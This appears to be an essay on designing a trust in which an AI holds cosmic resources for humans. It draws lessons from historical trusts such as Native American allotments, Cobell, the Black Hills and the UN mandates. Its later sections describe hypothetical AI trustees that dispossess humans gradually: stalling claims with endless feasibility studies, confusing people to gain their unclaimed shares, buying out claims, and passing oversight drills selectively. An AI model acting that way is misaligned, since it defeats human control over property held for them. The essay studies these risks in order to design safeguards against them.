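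If the resource divides easily, the trustee could release each person's share separately. It should allot the shares at random, or early claimants would take the best stars and people who thought longer would get what was left. An early claimant could receive a quarter of her share at once and the rest ten years later, so that she could learn from a mistake while most of her share was still safe.

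Individual release doesn't work for things that people can only use together. If one person may mine a living planet whenever she feels ready, everyone who wanted it untouched loses it. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" seems sensible here. A permanent change might need approval from a large majority, while a fairly small minority could postpone it. This favours people who want to leave things as they are, who could keep the planet closed forever unless each postponement expired after a set time and needed fresh support to renew.

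The trust also needs a default share for people who never choose. An equal slice of every common resource would be reasonable, since the trustee doesn't know what these people would prefer. The trustee could invest part of each person's share, send her the income, and let her change the arrangement at any time. She would never have to pass a test to keep her share.

Unclaimed shares must not go to the AI. Suppose humans hold half of everything and one person in ten never chooses. An AI that received their shares would gain 5% of everything by waiting, and more for each additional person it confused. If the unclaimed shares went to other humans instead, each claimant would get about 11% more, but no single person would gain much by keeping a neighbour undecided.

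Some people will refuse a share on principle, perhaps because they think nobody should own a star. That is also a choice, and the trustee could respect it by leaving their stars alone. Giving those stars to the AI would put them to the kind of use these people rejected.

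## Recognizing when waiting has become dispossession

Several governments have held land for people they considered unready to own it. The United States has done so the longest, holding Native American land in trust since 1887. It harmed the beneficiaries by releasing some of the land too early and by holding the rest for generations without keeping proper accounts.

### Released too early

The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, broke up reservations that tribes held in common and gave each head of a family 160 acres. Its sponsors wanted Native Americans to become farmers and give up tribal life. Under the text in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, the United States would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which any sale was void, and then hand it to the owner or the owner's heirs.

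This design named the beneficiaries, set an end date and banned early sales, but it also let the President extend the 25 years at his discretion. In 1906 the Burke Act let the Secretary of the Interior shorten the period by releasing land early to anyone he considered "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". The owner then received a fee patent, an ordinary deed, and could sell or mortgage the land. The local government could also tax it.

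Officials issued more than 32,000 of these patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and forced about 10,000 of them on people who hadn't consented (McMillen 2025, *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*). By 1908, the government's Indian Office had found that 60% of patent holders had already lost their land. The office tightened its procedures for a while, but in 1909 a "competency commission" on the Omaha reservation gave patents to people who had protested against getting them and to people who couldn't speak English, and the Omaha lost 95% of their land.

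In 1917 the Indian Office stopped assessing many people individually and announced that able-bodied adults with less than half Indian ancestry would get full control of their property. It issued more than 17,000 patents in the next few years. Even the officials who did assess people disagreed about what competence looked like. One agent argued in 1912 that asking for a patent was evidence of incompetence, since owners could use the land in the same way under the trust without paying tax. A superintendent on the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho took refusing a patent as a mark of competence. By these standards, owners who wanted to stay in the trust were more ready to leave it than owners who asked to leave.

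McMillen quotes a Kiowa woman named Tsomah, who explained in 1928 how she had lost her land. She hadn't wanted the patent. Once she had it, she owed tax she couldn't pay, on top of other debts, so she sold. A good test of her knowledge wouldn't have helped much, because she understood her position. She told officials that as soon as she heard about the patent, she had expected to mortgage or sell the land.

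Three Coeur d'Alene landowners, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused their patents and wouldn't pay the tax. The local superintendent told Antelope that all the Indians in the United States could meet in council for a year without changing the law. In 1923 a federal appeals court largely agreed with the landowners, holding that the 25-year tax exemption was a property right the government couldn't take away without consent. But the Indian Office then treated anyone who had accepted a patent, or mortgaged or sold the land, as having consented.

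Congress later let officials cancel some forced patents, but only if the owner hadn't sold or mortgaged the land. Officials cancelled fewer than 500, according to *Bordeaux v. Hunt* (1985), a decision of the US District Court for the District of South Dakota. The case concerned Clara Hudson, who received a patent she had apparently never applied for and sold her land about a year and a half later. When her family sued more than sixty years after the sale, the judge called the removal of the land from trust regrettable but legal.

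Forced patents were still a small part of the total loss. Native Americans had 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, although EBSCO puts the 1934 figure at 52 million. Rutgers notes that about 60 million of the lost acres were land that tribes ceded or the government sold as "surplus" after handing out individual plots. So roughly two thirds of the loss was land that the government never put in trust for any individual, and an auditor who checked only the individual plots would have missed it. Other owners kept their plots for the full 25 years and then sold them because they had no other way to support themselves, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*.

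### Held for too long

In 1934 Congress stopped dividing reservations and indefinitely extended the trust for plots still in it. The government collected the rent, timber and oil income from this land and was supposed to pay it to the owners. In *Cobell v. Norton* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. found that the government didn't know how many accounts it managed. Its system contained about 300,000, but the owners' lawyers thought there were more than 500,000. The government also didn't know the correct balances, and it had no current address for over 46,000 account holders.

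Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Reservation, brought the case in 1996. Berger's *Elouise Cobell* quotes her complaint that the government had imposed the system on its beneficiaries and was mismanaging their money, and that "we can't fire them".

The accounts became harder to repair with every generation. When an owner died, the heirs shared ownership of the plot, and their shares were later divided among their own heirs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) reports that ownership of 58,000 tracts had split into more than 1.4 million interests, an average of about 24 per tract. The Treasury had also allowed the destruction of documents more than six years and seven months old.

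In 2003 a judge ordered a full historical accounting, but Congress suspended the duty to provide it until the end of 2004 because the work might cost more than $6 billion. In 2008 another judge ruled that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress had provided, and awarded the owners $455.6 million instead. A year later the D.C. Circuit overturned this decision and held that the government still owed the owners an accounting. The two sides settled for $3.4 billion, of which $1.4 billion went to account holders and $2 billion to buying the tiny shares of land. The settlement became final in November 2012, and the owners never got the full accounting they had sued for.

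The trustee's own legislature had controlled both the duty to account and the budget for it. A trust for South would have the same defect if the AI managing the region could also decide how much computing power to spend on checking its records.

Still, many beneficiaries wanted the trust to continue. In the early 1920s, 228 Nez Perce people asked the government not to declare them competent, and in 1931 their leaders called trust protection, for which they had given up land, one of their property rights. The length of the holding period alone therefore seems to be the wrong measure of dispossession. The owners who lost their land in 1917 and those who couldn't get an account in 1996 had the same problem: the trustee could decide without them whether they stayed in the trust and on what terms.

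### Money for the Black Hills

The American government also holds money for several Sioux tribes who refuse to take it. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, it promised them a reservation that included the Black Hills of South Dakota, and agreed that they could give up land only if three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1874 an army expedition confirmed that there was gold in the hills. The government offered $6 million for them, but the Sioux leaders wouldn't accept less than $70 million.

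The U.S. Supreme Court described what happened next in its 1980 decision on the case. President Grant secretly told the army to stop keeping miners out. The army also took the horses and weapons of Sioux who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. Congress then refused to pay for more food unless the Sioux gave up the hills. Only 10% of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress enacted it anyway in 1877. The Sioux couldn't sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They lost in 1942, tried again, and won in 1980.

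The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus interest, which the Court of Claims set at 5% a year in *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979). The total was $102 million, according to PBS (2011), which is roughly what simple interest would give. Compounding at the same rate for 103 years would have produced about $2.6 billion, so the method of calculating interest mattered far more than most arguments about the land's original price.

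The tribes have never collected the money. Their attorney Mario Gonzalez, cited by SDPB (2022), says they could forfeit their claim to the hills by accepting it. Some tribal members have gone to court for a share because they think the land will never come back. The fund has grown. SDPB values it at $2 billion, but Nauman (2025) reports that the balance has never been public and that the usual figure of over $1 billion is speculation.

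A trustee may sometimes sell land and hold the money instead, so the courts needed a way to tell such a sale from a taking. They asked whether Congress had tried in good faith to pay the Sioux the full value of the hills. If it had, the sale would only have changed how the trustee invested their property. This test is useful for catching a trustee who swaps something valuable for something worth much less, but it would have allowed the sale at a fair price even though the owners didn't want to sell at that price. A trust for South would need a stricter rule for anything unique, because the AI could easily offer humans more energy than a living planet contains and claim that the exchange was generous.

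### Waiting lists in Hawaii

Congress set aside about 200,000 acres in 1921 for people with at least half Hawaiian ancestry, who could lease homesteads for a token rent. They couldn't sell the land, partly because Congress thought they would lose it if sales were allowed. The plan set no date or examination for lifting this restriction. People applied and waited for a plot.

Much of the land was dry or remote, and building roads and water pipes cost more than the managers had. Public agencies used some of the land for airports and other projects. Thousands of people joined the waiting list, many waited for decades, and some died waiting. Their children couldn't always take their place. If a man with exactly half Hawaiian ancestry has a daughter with a woman who has none, the daughter has a quarter and can't apply for a homestead. Slow administration can therefore reduce the number of people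 entitled to the land even if no one is removed from the list.

This failure differs from that of the American competency commissions because nobody had to decide that the applicants were unready. A trust for South could fail in this way too if humans had a clear right to claim a planet but no ship to reach it.

### Mandates and trust territories

After the First World War, the League of Nations applied the idea of trusteeship to whole countries. Its founding agreement said that colonies taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire contained "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves", and called their well-being a sacred trust. The victorious powers governed these territories under mandates from the League and sent it yearly reports. But most mandates had no end date. The League's supervisors couldn't visit to check the reports, and residents had to send petitions through the government they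 were complaining about.

South Africa received the League of Nations mandate for neighbouring South West Africa in 1920. When the League dissolved, South Africa refused to put the territory under the UN trusteeship system and extended its own racial laws there. Ethiopia and Liberia took South Africa to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1966, by its president's casting vote, that they had no legal right to bring the claim. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate that year, and in 1971 the court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal. South Africa stayed until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, after a long war.

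Australia, Britain and New Zealand were the trustees of Nauru, a small Pacific island rich in phosphate, and they wanted the phosphate for fertiliser. Australia governed the island on behalf of all three. A body owned by the three governments mined the phosphate and sold it cheaply to their farmers, while the islanders received a small royalty. As the mining destroyed more of the island, Australia offered to resettle the Nauruans on an island off Queensland. They refused because they would have stopped being a separate people with their own country. Nauru became independent in 1968, later sued Australia over the mined-out land, and settled the case in 1993.

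The United Nations supervised eleven trust territories after 1945, including Nauru. Independence or self-government was now an explicit goal. Residents could petition the UN directly, and UN missions visited to inspect conditions. The last trusteeship ended in 1994, when Palau became independent. This is a much better record than South West Africa's, but most ordinary colonies also became independent in these decades without a trustee.

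We can roughly separate the two influences by comparing each trust territory with a colony under the same ruler. French Togoland and French Cameroon became independent in 1960, the same year as most of France's other African territories. Belgium left its trust territory of Ruanda-Urundi in 1962, two years after it left the Congo. Australia governed the trust territory of New Guinea together with Papua, which was never under trusteeship, and the two became independent as one country in 1975. Britain left Tanganyika a little earlier than it left Uganda and Kenya, but Kenya had many more white settlers who opposed independence. These comparisons suggest that supervision by itself changed the dates very little.

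A fixed deadline may have done more. The UN gave Italy ten years from 1950 to prepare its former colony of Somaliland for independence, and the territory became independent on time in 1960. Britain had no such deadline for its neighbouring part of Somaliland, but granted it independence five days earlier so that the two could unite. The trust territory's deadline may have brought forward the British colony's independence too.

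Petitions helped people publicise a complaint, but they didn't stop a determined trustee. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it was their trustee. Islanders petitioned the UN in 1954 to end the tests, but the tests continued until 1958. The islands were part of a "strategic" trust territory, which was supervised by the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The last trusteeship to end, Palau's, was in this same territory, where the trustee could block its supervisor.

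By 1960 most governments had lost patience with testing whether colonies were ready to govern themselves. That year the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. That principle can't apply directly to a galaxy that nobody has learned to value, but it came from people who had seen how trustees used the argument that a population was unprepared.

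### What the cases can't show

A designer can't infer from these cases how often trusts fail. They are well known partly because they went wrong, while a trust that ends as planned, such as an aunt handing over a house on her nephew's 21st birthday, rarely appears in a court report. The cases also involved conquest and racial prejudice, which made it easy for trustees to mistake disagreement for incapacity.

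The beneficiaries mostly knew what they wanted, too. Antelope wanted to keep his land free of tax, the Sioux wanted the Black Hills, and the Nauruans wanted to stay a people. Their trustees overruled them. The humans who might one day divide North and South could really not know what the regions are worth to them, so the record doesn't show that waiting would be bad for them. It is better evidence of what trustees do when they can profit from declaring someone ready or unready. An AI trustee with plans for South could profit in the same way, whether or not the humans were really ignorant.

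### Losing control without a seizure

In all of these cases, the trustee began with far more power than the beneficiaries. Humans might begin as the trustee's equals and still end up in the same position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI tried to seize power. Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to listen to people. The losses reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the law, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to resist those changes.

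Suppose this happened over the first century of a trust for South. The register might still list every human owner, and an elected assembly might still vote on the region's future. But AI systems would write the assembly's briefings, pay most of the taxes that funded the courts, and operate the only ships that could reach South. If the assembly voted to claim a planet, the trustee could accept the decision and then withhold the planet, without cancelling anybody's claim, by beginning a feasibility study that never ended.

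Critics reply that people with loyal AI advisers wouldn't drift into dispossession, because they could ask whether they were losing control and tell their advisers to prevent it. If humans also owned most of the capital, they could pay for whatever the advisers recommended. On this view, the danger is disloyal AI, and gradual disempowerment adds little to it. People can also keep political influence after institutions stop needing their work, as pensioners do.

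The reply is strong for one person who can protect herself alone, but weaker when protection needs everyone to act together. An honest adviser might tell each owner that refusing to use the cheapest AI manager would cost her money and make no difference to who controls South. All the owners could follow this good advice and still lose control. The example of pensioners is also slightly too comforting, because today's workers have reason to protect pensioners in that they expect to become pensioners themselves, while an AI doesn't expect to become human.

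People might stay comfortable while they are being dispossessed. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AI systems that cared even slightly about humans could keep them well with a trivial share of their resources, and that humanity may hand over control to its own AI systems without conflict. Humans would then have good lives on a tiny share of the cosmos, but they would lose the chance to grow into anything that needs more, and their share would eventually run out of energy.

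Commenters on the essay doubted that this arrangement would be stable. One thought that humans would go extinct if the AI systems valued them slightly less, and would share real power if the systems valued them slightly more. Another noted that the public benefits from the Apollo 11 engines that Jeff Bezos recovered from the sea floor and gave to the Smithsonian, but didn't choose the gift. People living well on whatever an AI decides to provide are in a similar position. Surveys of human happiness therefore can't show whether a trust still works, because people may be content even after losing all control over the property held for them.

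### Warning signs and remedies

The past cases suggest five warning signs. Each has a remedy that the parties would need to write into the trust at the start, while humans can still insist on it.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee moves the release date | Native American allotments, in both directions | No change without the beneficiaries' recorded consent |
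| Accounts are missing or late | The accounts in Cobell's case | Beneficiaries keep their own copies, and gaps count against the trustee |
| The trustee offers something else instead | The Black Hills, and resettlement from Nauru | No exchange of unique property without consent, and no loss of the claim for accepting money |
| The trustee profits from the property | Nauru's phosphate | The trustee pays an independently set price or returns the profit |
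| Beneficiaries can't enforce their rights | South West Africa, and the Sioux before 1920 | A right to sue, independent funds, and physical means that the trustee doesn't control |

There can be good reasons to postpone the release date. Humans might vote for another fifty years of study because they were still unsure, and the Nez Perce wanted to keep their protection. But failing to object shouldn't count as consent. The Indian Office counted people as willing if they had signed for a patent they thought they couldn't refuse. In a trust for South, silence should leave the original terms in force, so that an AI couldn't get an extension by wearing people down. Beneficiaries who reach the release date should also be free to leave their share in trust. Otherwise, the trustee could use the date to push them into owning something they can't yet maintain.

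A rule on missing accounts needs a penalty. In Cobell's case, the owners claimed that the government had failed to pay out $3.6 billion and had gained another $43.4 billion from keeping the money. The judge didn't give them the full benefit of the usual presumption against a trustee with bad records, and relied on the government's statistical model. He had some reason to, since part of the money that passed through the accounts belonged to other people. But if a trustee can estimate its own debt after losing the records, it has little reason to keep them. The parties could agree at the start that the trustee will forfeit a fixed share of its own property for each year without proper accounts. This would be crude, but much cheaper than reconstructing a century of records.

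Beneficiaries may also have good reasons to keep the accounts private. When CNN asked the government for the balance of the Black Hills fund, the Oglala Sioux objected. According to Nauman, they argued that publishing it would help others bargain against them and would increase the pressure to hand the money out. Their treasurer already had the statements. So the trustee should report fully to the beneficiaries and let them decide who else sees the figures. If there are ten billion beneficiaries, reporting to all of them amounts to publication, so they might prefer to have an elected committee read the sensitive parts.

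Substitution is hardest to resist when people need the money. The Sioux have had to choose between the payment and the claim, and the tribes that hold out for the land give up income that poor families could use. An AI that wanted South could deliberately create the same choice by offering large payments to anyone who gave up the claim. The trust could avoid this by paying out income as a matter of right. If the AI collects starlight in South, humans should be able to spend the rent without weakening their claim. Then only people who prefer the money to the claim would have a reason to sell.

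Trustees normally benefit somewhat, since they have to be paid for their work. Nauru's trustees benefited much more, because they also bought the phosphate and could set its price. In that situation, it helps to compare the trustees' price with what an unrelated buyer would pay. But if one AI controls all the ships, there may be no unrelated buyer for a galaxy. The safest rule would then be to bar the trustee from using the property for itself at all, even though this wastes some of what the property could produce.

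The loss of enforcement deserves attention first, since humans can't make a trustee follow the other four remedies without it. A legal right to sue wouldn't be enough. By 1876 the Sioux had a treaty that clearly favoured them, but they couldn't feed themselves if they insisted on its terms. It would be useful to estimate each year how long humans could manage if the trustee stopped cooperating. If that time falls from fifty years to six months, the trust is in danger even if its accounts are perfect and the AI has honoured every request so far. Humans would need to restore some independent supply of food, energy and computing power before then, and they should probably agree on the minimum time in advance, because a comfortable population will find reasons to accept a lower one.

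A regular drill could show whether the formal rights still work. Each year, an assembly chosen by lot could demand one planet, ship or account from the trustee, take control of it with its own people and machines, and run it for a while. The first year in which the trustee refused or stalled, or the humans couldn't run what they had taken back, would mark fairly clearly when dispossession began. A patient AI trustee could pass every drill by returning planets it had no use for, so the assembly should sometimes ask for one the AI would strongly prefer to keep.
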